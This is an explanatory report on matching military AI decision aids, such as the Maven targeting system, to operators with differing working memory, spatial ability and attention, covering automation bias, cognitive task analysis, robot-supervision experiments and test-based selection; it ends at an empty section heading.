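# Fitting Military AI Decision Aids to Operators with Different Cognitive Abilities

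## Operators, decision aids and the problem of fit

A military decision aid is software that finds, sorts or recommends things for a person, who can accept or reject its output. It may draw a box around a possible missile launcher in a satellite image, propose a new route for a drone, or sound a warning when a radar track looks hostile. The operator is the person who uses the aid, supervises it or works alongside it. Thousands of operators may use the same aid, and they differ in how much they can hold in mind, how well they direct their attention and how easily they picture a place from another angle. An aid that saves one operator effort may overload another, and some operators may miss errors that others catch. Fitting aids and operators to each other is a problem in human factors, the study of how people perform with machines, and much of the evidence predates today's AI.

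### Three jobs

In target checking, software proposes a target and the operator confirms or refuses it. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple cockpit version of this task. Forty military aircrew flew a low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds they saw a picture and a statement, supposedly from an accompanying AI drone, about where a target lay in relation to a landmark. They had ten seconds to mark the statement correct or incorrect while still flying. On the first flight they got about half of the answers wrong, roughly what guessing would give.

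When one operator supervises several unmanned vehicles, the vehicles mostly drive themselves. The operator watches their video for targets, edits their routes and intervenes when one goes off course. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, a review for the US Air Force Research Laboratory by Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), describes how automation removes manual tasks but increases the number and variety of tasks one person is responsible for. The operator therefore has to keep switching attention between streams of information.

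Watching sensors for threats is usually a quieter job, in which the operator waits for rare, unpredictable events. Brady and colleagues expect better systems to make the waiting harder, because errors will become rarer and more complex, and recognising one will take a fuller grasp of the situation. Speed adds another difficulty. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), a serving Air Force officer cites the general who heads Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI cut the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster warnings make crews safer but leave analysts little time to check them on the way.

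### Maven and the war with Iran

The best-documented aid now in service is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map; in 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. On the same screen, the operator validates a label, picks a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Analysts can now also use language models to query the data in plain English. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people matched the output of a cell that had needed more than 2,000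 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

The United States used Maven heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, or about one every minute and a half. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

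Sources disagree on whether judgement kept up with the pace. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigour. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The hardest case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed 156 civilians by the count in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, and more than 170 by Klare's. The Pentagon has not released its findings. O'Connor summarises media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, whereas the officials cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. According to Semafor, reviewers who did not compare new satellite pictures with old ones had little reason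 to doubt that the site was military. If so, a sharper operator with the same screen and the same few minutes might well have approved the strike too, because ability helps only when the aid and the procedure give the operator the information to use it.

### Abilities and passing states

Four abilities recur in the research. Psychologists measure them with memory tasks, figure-rotation puzzles, computerised multitasking tests and, for attention control, mostly questionnaires.

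| Ability | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding and using information over a few seconds while doing something else | A drone operator keeps a grid reference in mind while answering the radio |
| Attention control | Keeping attention on what matters and moving it when needed | A radar operator leaves a noisy but harmless track to look at a faint new one |
| Spatial ability | Picturing objects and places and mentally turning or moving them | A pilot matches a drone's view from the north with the view from a cockpit heading east |
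| Multitasking ability | Losing little performance when tasks must be done together | A vehicle supervisor reroutes one robot without missing a target in another's video |

These are traits, which stay fairly stable from month to month. Fatigue, stress and boredom are states, which can change within a shift. Workload (the mental effort a task demands of a particular operator) and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) vary in the same way. Brady and colleagues describe a chain in which traits influence states, states influence the operator's actions, and those actions produce the result, while the operating environment strengthens or weakens each link. For example, people with greater working memory tend to stay more alert through long, uneventful periods. Stress reduces working memory, so an operator who tested well in calm conditions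 may perform like a much weaker one under fire. States may even predict performance better than traits do, and a test at recruitment cannot show how tired someone will be on a later shift.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is the operator's belief that the aid will help in an uncertain situation, such as a patrol leader's belief that the drone's software will spot an ambush. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output or leaving a task to it, as when the patrol leader takes the road that the software marked as clear. Researchers who study alarms often use "reliance" more narrowly, to mean doing nothing while the aid is silent, and use "compliance" for responding when it gives a signal. Operators' reliance on an aid does not always match their trust in it. Brady and colleagues point out that an overloaded operator may rely on an aid they think is mediocre, and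 a confident expert may overrule one they think is good.

Trust calibration is the match between the operator's trust and the aid's actual performance. If an aid finds tanks well in desert sun but badly in snow, an analyst with well-calibrated trust knows this and trusts its output more in the desert. Judging the match requires measuring the aid as well as the person. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, therefore separates trustworthiness, which includes measurable properties of the machine, from the user's trust. The most important of these properties is reliability, the share of cases in which the aid is right. Rehman (2026) notes in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that misplaced trust also produces heavy use, so heavy use alone does not show that trust is well calibrated.

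Automation bias means following the aid when it is wrong, known as an error of commission, or failing to act because it gave no warning, known as an error of omission (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). An officer makes the first error by approving a strike on a bus that the software labelled a missile carrier, and a sensor operator makes the second by overlooking an incoming drone because no alarm sounded.

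Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which operators reject the aid's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues' military example is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. O'Connor recalls that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. The crew's error may therefore have come more from temporary stress than from a settled distrust of machines, so the case is weak evidence of how a calm crew would treat the same output.

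### Supervising a machine and teaming with it

Defence documents often describe AI systems as teammates, but Brady and colleagues use the word more strictly. In their usage, an operator who only monitors an automated system or delegates tasks to it is supervising it. A human-machine team consists of people and AI systems that share a goal and depend on one another's work, which requires coordination and shared knowledge. Team members also monitor and multitask, so the distinction depends on the relationship between operator and system rather than on the operator's tasks.

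The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* draws a similar line between tools and teammates. A soldier may depend heavily on a rifle or a map, but neither is a member of the team. It also records an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who would drop the team metaphor because it implies more than designers can deliver and obscures the fact that the human is in control. The committee kept the metaphor as a design goal but conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of it.

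On either view, an officer who works through Maven's yellow boxes is supervising, as were most of the people in the experiments. When Brady and colleagues pooled the research on individual differences, they found too few studies of teaming to include. Research on ability and automation is therefore mainly about supervision, and its findings may not apply to a drone that negotiates a plan with its pilot.

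### Why the pairing matters

Several experiments cited by Brady and colleagues suggest that the benefit of an automated system depends on who is using it. Statisticians call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor, such as the type of aid, depends on another, such as the operator's ability. The invented scores below give the percentage of suggested targets that two operators judge correctly with each of two aids. One aid presents the evidence and leaves the judgement to the operator, and the other recommends an answer.

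| | Aid that shows evidence | Aid that recommends | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with high working memory | 90 | 84 | −6 |
| Operator with low working memory | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Average | 80 | 82 | +2 |

A buyer who saw only the averages would give everyone the recommending aid, which would worsen the abler operator's performance. The interaction is the difference between the two operators' changes, 10 − (−6), or 16 points. If both operators had gained two points, the interaction would be zero, and the buyer could ignore working memory when choosing between these aids.

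However, building two versions of an aid is worthwhile only when different operators do better with different versions, as in the table, and the difference is large enough to justify the cost of building and maintaining both. An interaction alone is not enough. If the recommending aid raised one operator's score by ten points and the other's by three, the interaction would be seven points, but the same aid would be best for both.

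Interactions are also hard to detect. In an experiment with four separate groups of equal size, one for each combination of operator type and aid, the margin of error on the interaction is twice that on the average difference between the aids. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average difference of the same number of points. This is a difficulty for a field that, as Brady and colleagues found, relies on small experiments whose results vary.

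### What can be changed

Anyone who wants a better fit can change the aid, the display, the training or the person chosen for the job. Choosing people works for small specialist crews, but it can do less for a system with more than 100,000 users, many of whom already hold their posts.

Changing the aid mainly means setting its degree of automation, or how much of the task it does, from showing information to recommending or taking an action. Adaptive automation adjusts that degree to the operator's state or performance. Sheridan similarly proposed adjusting automation to differences between users, though he offered hypotheses and no data. Buyers also have to ask for the features they want. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to prevent such harm and so do not get them.

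The display determines transparency, which is how much the aid shows of its reasoning, confidence and expected results. In the experiment by Hurault and colleagues, training the aircrew with 45 minutes of practice improved their target checking without any change to the software.

Most experiments on these changes used scripted aids, whose outputs the experimenter writes in advance with a fixed share of wrong ones. Hurault and colleagues, for example, made half of their drone's statements false. Because participants all face the same rate of error, it is easier to trace differences in performance to the people, the display or the training. But scripted aids are less realistic, and Hurault and colleagues say that their results do not address what AI can or cannot do.

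A learned model has no fixed error rate in the field. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 Pentagon data in which human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects and Maven about 60%, with Maven falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are too old to describe Maven today, but they show how much reliability can vary with conditions. The consistency of an aid's accuracy may also affect how people use it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. They add that current AI tends to fail by producing plausible falsehoods, which are harder to notice than a plain malfunction. Experiments with scripted aids are therefore good evidence of how people of differing ability respond to help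 and to error, but not of when a current AI system will be wrong or how convincing its mistakes will look.

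## Analysing what the job demands of the operator

The first step in designing a decision aid is to find where the job will exceed some operators' abilities. Watching people work reveals only part of this, because an observer cannot see them noticing, remembering and judging. The tasks must also be considered together. According to *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a critical review of how to divide work between people and machines, each team member must be able to perform each of its functions and also all of them together, including coordinating with the other members. A sensor operator who can follow a vehicle, answer a radio and read a map may still fail when all three must be done in the same minute.

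### Interviewing people who know the job

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for identifying the mental skills and demands of a job, mainly through interviews and observation. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a simplified version that Militello's team developed for the US Navy, so that instructors with no background in psychology could use it. It consists of three interviews, which analysts can use together or separately:

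- **Task diagram.** An experienced operator breaks the job into three to six steps and picks out those that need difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less.
- **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks for short examples of particular skills, such as spotting an anomaly, predicting what will happen next or working around faulty equipment. Follow-up questions cover the cues the operator used and what makes the skill hard.
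- **Simulation interview.** The operator works through a made-up incident, on paper or in a simulator, and then goes back over each decision. The interviewer asks what the operator noticed, which actions they rejected and where a less experienced person would struggle.

A more skilled interviewer can use the older critical decision method, an interview of up to two hours about one difficult incident the operator experienced. Discussing a real incident helps experts recall details they otherwise find hard to put into words.

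The analysis produces a table of difficult judgements, with the cues and common errors for each. Suppose radar operators say they recognise a decoy by a slight change of speed over 20 seconds. Some of them will forget the earlier speeds when a radio call interrupts them. A designer could keep the last 20 seconds of speeds on the screen, which would reduce the demand on working memory while leaving the decision to the operator.

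The *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2021) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, makes such interviews the first step of a project. The team then analyses the interviewees' accounts for common themes, designs a prototype and evaluates it. MITRE allows six months to a year for a project of this kind.

### Planning for an aircraft that does not exist

Interviews about past incidents describe today's job, which is a problem when new automation is about to change it. In 2019 the US Army asked Militello to work out how many crew its future helicopters would need on different missions. Militello's team combined cognitive task analysis with other methods into Integrated Cognitive Analyses for Human-Machine Teaming, and applied it over nine months. In the *Journal of Aircraft*, Ernst, Militello and Roth divide it into six activities:

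1. **Represent the future world.** The team describes the missions, equipment and threats that crews will face.
2. **Identify cognitive requirements.** Experts in current operations help the team work out what crews must notice, judge and decide.
3. **Identify new demands.** The team adds what the future equipment and tactics will require. These first three activities lead to candidate designs, each with its own division of work between crew and automation.
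4. **Explore interdependencies.** For each design, the team traces where people and automation will need information or action from each other, including when something goes wrong.
5. **Model and simulate.** A computer model runs through the mission's tasks to estimate how much each crew member will have to do, and when.
6. **Analyse the trade-offs.** The team compares the designs, for example by setting a smaller crew against a higher risk of overload.

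This combination of methods was unusual, since a 2019 review by Roth, Sushereba and Militello found that most published projects for dividing work between people and machines had used only one. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (Ernst, Roth and colleagues, 2019) argues that older approaches used the machine's strengths well but not the human's, coped badly with unexpected events and underestimated the work of managing automation.

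That last mistake matters most for operators who are already near their limit. Ernst, Militello and colleagues (2020), in *Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study*, explain that automating a task does not remove all of its workload, because the crew then has to monitor what the automation is doing, check which mode it is in and anticipate its next move. If planning a route took 30 units of effort and supervising the automated planner takes 20, the saving is 10. For an operator who finds supervision harder than planning, automation would increase the workload. The study also lists seven changes that would affect the crew's workload, including directing small drones launched from the helicopter, combining data from more sensors and managing several levels of autonomy.

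After the nine-month project, Militello's team told the Army that complex attack and reconnaissance missions would need a full crew, but that a smaller crew with more automation would probably be feasible for predictable missions such as resupply. The Army cancelled its planned attack and reconnaissance helicopter in 2024, before any crew could test that advice in service.

### Measuring the human and the machine alike

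Once a system exists, testers need to know whether a failure began with the operator, the machine or the way they worked together. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, offers a framework for this. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures into capability (what the team brings to the test), interaction (how its members work together during the test) and performance (the outcome), and lists measures of each for the human, the machine and the whole team.

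A tester who assesses a person's attention and judgement should also assess their counterparts in the machine, its information processing and decision algorithms. Wojton and colleagues give the example of a drone that finds survivors in a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them out and takes them to a medic. If help comes too late, the medic may have been exhausted, the robot may have been short of power, or the drone's message may have reached the robot late. The count of survivors would be the same in each case, but the remedies would differ. A good result can also hide a weakness, because one team member may perform badly without harming the mission that day.

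Wojton and colleagues class intelligence as a capability but put working memory and the allocation of attention under interaction, alongside other things that change during a test. This fits the finding that stress reduces working memory, and it implies that testers should measure operators under mission conditions as well as beforehand. The briefing's list of human traits does not include spatial ability, so testers would have to add it for jobs that involve maps and remote cameras. The framework is a guide to choosing measures, and the briefing reports no trial of whether testers who use it find more faults.

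### One operator, four robots or eight

Supervising a team of ground robots shows how a task analysis and an experiment can complement each other. In the job that Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010), in *RoboLeader*, simulated for the US Army Research Laboratory, robots drive through a town on planned routes while one operator watches their cameras for armed insurgents and roadside bombs. A task diagram for that job might look like this, with illustrative links to the abilities involved:

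| Step | What makes it hard | Main abilities | With RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the videos | Targets appear among soldiers and civilians in several small pictures | Attention control | The operator still does it |
| Mark a bomb on the map | The operator must match a view from the street with a map seen from above | Spatial ability | The operator still does it |
| Notice that a route must change | The news may arrive while the operator is studying a video | Multitasking ability | RoboLeader does it |
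| Plan the new route | It must avoid danger and known targets but still cover new ground | Spatial ability, working memory | RoboLeader proposes a route, and the operator accepts or edits it |

RoboLeader is a simulated software agent that coordinates the robots and changes their routes. Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011), in *RoboLeader*, describe it as a go-between that the operator deals with instead of managing each robot. When an area is found to be blocked or hostile, RoboLeader identifies the robots whose routes cross it. It plots a tight detour by repeatedly choosing the next junction closest to the destination, then rejoins the old route. It can also divert robots to an urgent location and afterwards send them on to their original destinations. Later experiments varied how much RoboLeader decided and what kinds of error it made.

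The 2010 experiment had 30 paid participants from the Orlando area, 17 men and 13 women. Chen and colleagues assigned them at random to work with or without RoboLeader, then gave them a questionnaire on attention control and two tests of spatial ability, one on rotated cubes and one on compass directions. After about an hour of training, everyone did one half-hour mission with four robots and another with eight, in varying order. Each mission contained ten insurgents, ten bombs and six events that required a new route. Five times per mission, the screen went blank and participants answered a question that tested their situation awareness, such as which robot was closest to a given area.

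| Average result | 4 robots, no RoboLeader | 8 robots, no RoboLeader | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, out of 10 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Workload rating | 67 | 71 | 61 | 67 |

With twice as many robots, operators found about 12 of the 20 targets instead of 15. Workload rose, and situation awareness fell by almost half. The extra cameras did not help, because one person still had to look at all the pictures.

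Participants with higher spatial ability found more insurgents and more bombs. After allowing for the other factors, the correlation was about 0.45 for insurgents and 0.54 for bombs, calculated as r = √(F / (F + 26)) from the F statistics that Chen and colleagues report (6.63 and 10.66). These correlations are substantial for a test that takes only a few minutes. But with 30 participants the estimates are rough, and the true correlation for insurgents could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7.

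Attention control had no significant effect on the number of targets found, but participants who scored higher on it reported lower workload. Participants rated both their own attention control and their workload, so the link may partly reflect how favourably people describe themselves.

RoboLeader shortened the average mission by 13%, from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes, but did not significantly improve target detection. It also did not make up for low spatial ability. If anything, it helped participants with high spatial ability slightly more in finding bombs, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Average workload was about five points lower with RoboLeader, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

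The breakdown of the job suggests a reason. RoboLeader planned the routes but left the operator to search for targets, and the losses with eight robots came in that search. Chen and colleagues cite earlier researchers who had advised automating navigation before target recognition when one person controls many robots. The RoboLeader experiment could not settle which to automate first because it included no aid for recognising targets, but it does show that help with routes was not enough to make eight robots manageable.

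They also suspect complacency, since the RoboLeader group enlarged the robots' videos less often. The evidence for this is weak, because shorter missions leave less time for enlarging videos, and the people who enlarged more of them did not find significantly more targets.

### Where the analysis goes wrong

A task analysis can describe the job accurately and still fail to identify the operators it would overload. One cause is designing for an average user. Without RoboLeader, operators found an average of 5.0 insurgents with eight robots (standard deviation 1.7). An operator one standard deviation above that average matched the average operator with four robots, while an operator one standard deviation below it found about three. A commander who set the number of robots by the average would give some operators too many and others too few. The executive summary of the 2020 helicopter study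 also treats aircrew as one group. It concludes that the Army was on track to prevent harmful overload but does not identify which crew members would reach their limit first.

Relying on experts causes a different kind of omission. Practice makes skills automatic, so a pilot who has read maps for 20 years may not mention map reading as a demand. Interviewing people with several levels of experience helps. When Militello worked with a children's hospital on training doctors to recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the team interviewed four interns and four senior trainees as well as six experienced doctors. But experience is not the same as ability, so to learn where a job exceeds some people's spatial ability or working memory, analysts would have to test those abilities and include people who score low on them.

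The analysis may also cover only today's system. Militello acknowledges this as an early criticism of cognitive task analysis, which the integrated method is meant to address. Experts may still misjudge a future cockpit that they can only imagine. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends testing new aids in realistic scenarios that include difficult and extreme cases, using several measures of workload and situation awareness.

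A person's limits also depend partly on the system's design. A NASA presentation, *Enabling novel collaborative control paradigms for HMT in eVTOL* (2025), warns that simply swapping tasks between human and machine can make human limits look the same under every design. In *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang (2017) gave 48 participants one of three versions of a drone-control display. Those with the improved version had the lowest workload and coped best when the task became more demanding. An analyst who had studied only the worst display might have concluded that the job needed more capable operators.

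### Evidence that the methods help

The best evidence concerns the quality of the information from the interviews. In Militello's study, 12 psychology graduate students interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians. After a six-hour workshop on the simplified method, the students gathered accurate and relevant information about the thinking involved and turned it into training materials. Experts rated those materials without knowing which group each student belonged to. Zhang's results lend some support to the modelling stage, since computer models of the tasks helped predict participants' workload.

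Evidence of better performance comes mostly from medicine, and Militello, who reports it, also took part in the work. In one study, ten doctors used both their usual electronic records and an application that showed a patient's cancer-screening history on one screen, which was designed after a task analysis. With the application, they answered more accurately, finished 29% faster and reported less than half the mental effort. But the usual records spread the same information across several screens, so a competent designer might have achieved much of the gain without the task analysis interviews.

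The sepsis project is harder to judge. The hospital still uses the training, and senior staff say trainees have become better at recognising the condition. However, the formal study compared experts with novices in the simulated cases and did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones. The experts' odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times the novices', but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, which is compatible with no difference.

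None of these studies compared an aid based on task analysis with one that other designers had built for the same job without it, and none reported whether operators of lower ability gained more. The integrated method has so far produced recommendations to the Army and to NASA, which used it to advise on crews for Mars missions. Militello names the labour it requires as its main drawback. A cheaper test would be to use a task analysis to predict which steps will be too hard for which operators, then check the prediction with an experiment like the one with four and eight robots.

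## Testing operators and selecting them

Once analysts know which abilities a job strains, a military service can test people for those abilities before assigning them. Pilots and air traffic controllers have long taken such tests. Jobs built around decision aids are newer, and the case for using tests to select their operators depends on how well the tests predict performance with an aid and whether that performance is the right thing to predict.

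### What the tests ask

The items below are invented, but each follows the format of a common test. The table also includes fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve unfamiliar problems, because it comes up often in research on monitoring and multitasking.

| Ability | Test | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Complex span task | Read the letter K, decide whether 3 × 2 + 1 = 8, read the letter T, check another sum. After five rounds, recall the letters in order |
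| Spatial ability (objects) | Cube Comparison Test | Two drawings each show three lettered faces of a cube. Could they show the same cube? |
| Spatial ability (directions) | Spatial Orientation Test | A map shows your aircraft flying south. In the view ahead, a car park lies to the left of a building. On which side of the building is it? (East) |
| Attention control | Attention Control Scale, a questionnaire | How true is this of you, from 1 to 4? "I can work well while people talk nearby" |
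| Multitasking ability | SynWin, a computer simulation | At the same time, remember a list of letters, add numbers, watch a gauge and listen for a high tone |
| Fluid intelligence | Letter Sets Test | Which group breaks the rule: ABCD, JKLM, PQRT or EFGH? (PQRT) |

Two tests with the same label may measure different things. Mentally rotating a cube and working out which way is east are both called "spatial", but a person can be much better at one than the other. Brady and colleagues warn that researchers use the term loosely, so anyone comparing studies should check which test the participants took.

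Multitasking scores need similar care. Suppose Diaz scores 90 on each task alone and 72 when doing them together, while Cole scores 70 alone and 66 together. Cole has the greater multitasking ability because Cole's score drops by 4 points and Diaz's drops by 18. But Diaz still does better on the combined task, so a test that recorded only combined performance would rank Diaz higher.

Researchers usually measure attention control, unlike the other abilities, by asking people about themselves. People's beliefs about their own attention depend partly on whom they compare themselves with, so a fighter pilot surrounded by other fighter pilots may report ordinary concentration. Job applicants can also work out which answers look good. A performance test avoids both problems because it scores what people do. In one common version, a light flashes on one side of the screen just before a letter appears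 briefly on the other, and anyone who glances at the flash misses the letter.

The questionnaire does pick up some real differences. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) gave it to 303 American undergraduates, who averaged 49.6 on its scale of 20 to 80. They also asked how much computer help the students would want in spotting targets if the computer were right 90% of the time. On a scale from no help (0%) to full computer control (100%), the lowest-scoring quarter chose 67.5% on average and the highest-scoring quarter 61.5%. Comparing only the lowest and highest scorers makes a link look stronger than it is, and this gap corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.13 across all the students.

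In the laboratory tasks that followed, people with low scores again preferred more automation. But participants performed better with a level the experimenters assigned than with one they picked themselves, so Thropp and colleagues warned engineers that operators may not want the level of control they need. Researchers also dispute whether attention control or working memory better explains who copes when an aid is wrong, and a questionnaire is a poor way to settle this.

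### The Air Force meta-analysis

The Air Force review by Brady and colleagues includes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The reviewers searched the literature for correlations between personal characteristics and performance. They included only studies in which an automated system helped the participants, so they left out experiments in which people simply flew a drone by remote control. Many papers did not report the needed correlations, so the reviewers calculated them from other statistics or obtained them from the original researchers.

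They then averaged the correlations, weighting each by its study's sample size. For example, if a study of 90 people found a correlation of .40 and a study of 30 people found .60, the sample-weighted correlation would be (90 × .40 + 30 × .60) / 120, or .45. Their model also allowed the true correlation to differ between studies, since the simulators, tasks and participants differed.

Spatial ability correlated most strongly with performance using automation (.52), followed by working memory (.43) and attention control (.33). Brady and colleagues also pooled studies of multitasking and of monitoring, in which people watch for rare events, whether or not those studies involved automation. The table also includes two personality traits, conscientiousness (being careful and self-disciplined) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions).

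| Characteristic | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
| Attention control (self-report) | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Fluid intelligence | No studies found | .40 | .42 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

Conscientiousness is the only one of these traits whose correlation with performance changes sign. Conscientious people do somewhat better at long watches and very slightly worse at multitasking. Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious operators want to check details themselves when they would do better to leave them to the automation. They cite an experiment in which conscientious people relied less on automation under heavy workload, and were less accurate and missed more tasks. They think training that explains what the aid can do might correct this.

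Monitoring performance was also better among people who tackled the cause of their stress (.34) and worse among those who tried to ignore it (−.33).

The estimates for automation are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness runs from .08 to .42, and the one for extraversion runs from −.44 to .36, which is too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative. Brady and colleagues had too few studies to test whether the correlations change with the aid's reliability or the type of task. At least one of their results is hard to believe as printed. They report that easily bored people perform better with automation (.31), but their explanation, that it is difficult to stay alert through long periods of monitoring, would predict the opposite.

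The evidence on working memory also comes from a small group of researchers. Brady and colleagues cite four studies to show that working memory predicts performance with automation, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman is an author of all four. That is no reason to doubt any of them, but the finding would be more secure if other laboratories confirmed it using other simulators.

Brady and colleagues found no study that related general mental ability, the broad capacity that most entrance exams try to measure, to performance with automation. This is the most serious gap for anyone planning to use their results. General ability predicts performance in most jobs, with correlations of about .40 or more after statistical correction, and it overlaps heavily with working memory. The .43 correlation for working memory may therefore largely reflect general ability, which the services already test.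 Brady and colleagues' correlations also apply only to supervision, because studies of teaming are so scarce.

A much larger body of research on a related job, air traffic control, makes correlations of this size plausible. *A meta-analysis on air traffic controllers selection* pooled 51 studies covering 65,839 people and found an average correlation of .37 between cognitive tests and success in training. Short-term working memory and visual-spatial processing were among the stronger predictors, each with a correlation above .30. However, passing a controllers' course is a different outcome from using a decision aid well, and the research on automation has far fewer participants.

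### What a correlation of .43 is worth

Suppose a service has 100 applicants for 30 posts supervising drones, and takes the 30 with the highest working memory scores. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the expected improvement over choosing at random is

gain = r × i

where r is the correlation between test and performance, and i is the average test score of those chosen, in standard deviations above the average applicant. For the top 30%, i is 1.16. The gain is therefore .43 × 1.16, or 0.50 standard deviations. If randomly chosen operators would find 12 of 20 targets on average, with a standard deviation of 3, the selected group would find about 13.5.

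That is a good return for a test that costs little to give. But the test is far more dependable for improving the group's performance than for identifying individual good operators. Working memory explains only .43², or about 18%, of the variance in performance, and the rest comes from other factors, including other abilities, experience, sleep and luck. About three in ten of the people selected would still perform below the average applicant, and about four in ten of those rejected would have performed above it.

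The calculation also assumes that the service would otherwise choose at random, but it already has an entrance exam. Suppose that exam has a correlation of .40 with performance and .70 with the working memory test. Using both tests together raises the correlation with performance from .40 to about .45. The expected gain rises from 0.46 to 0.52 standard deviations, and the extra 0.06 is worth about a fifth of a target in the example above. The .70 is an assumption, but a service can measure the actual correlation by giving both tests to the same recruits before it pays for a new selection programme.

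### Performing well and gaining most

A test score that correlates with performance using an aid can help predict who will perform well with it, but not who will gain most from it, because high performers may have done just as well without it. Measuring the gain requires performance scores both with and without the aid.

In the invented example below, the aid raises the average score from 60 to 70, the standard deviation is 10 throughout, and working memory correlates .43 with performance when people use the aid. Only the correlation without the aid changes from row to row. The high and low operators are one standard deviation above and below average in working memory.

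| Correlation without the aid | High working memory: expected score without → with | Low working memory: expected score without → with | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 62.0 → 74.3 | 58.0 → 65.7 | High, by 4.6 points |
| .43 | 64.3 → 74.3 | 55.7 → 65.7 | Neither |
| .60 | 66.0 → 74.3 | 54.0 → 65.7 | Low, by 3.4 points |

All three rows fit the meta-analysis equally well. A commander could use the .43 figure to choose whom to put at an aided workstation, but it would not help in deciding which 10 of 30 operators should get a copy of the aid.

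The same split appears in real data. In the first RoboLeader experiment, spatial ability predicted who performed well but not clearly who gained from the agent. Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues (2019) found both patterns in one air traffic control simulation, reported in *One size fits one*, a presentation of research supported by the Australian Army. They estimated multitasking ability from what people's scores on separate cognitive tasks had in common, then had people control traffic manually or with automation meant to ease multitasking. When operators accepted aircraft into a sector and handed them on to the next, the effect of automation depended on their multitasking ability. Better multitaskers were also better at detecting conflicts between aircraft and had better situation awareness, but automation did not improve either measure at any level of ability.

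Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues conclude that the Army could gain by matching automation to people, and that assigning a capable operator to a task may make automation unnecessary. Their results support this for two routine tasks in one simulator. But for conflict detection, the task where a mistake would be most serious, the sensible course was to pick good multitaskers. Researchers have continued to study the question. Greenwell-Barnden's doctoral thesis, *Less is More* (2023), examined automation that does only a small part of the task, and *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examined automation that makes mistakes.

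### Choosing a pair

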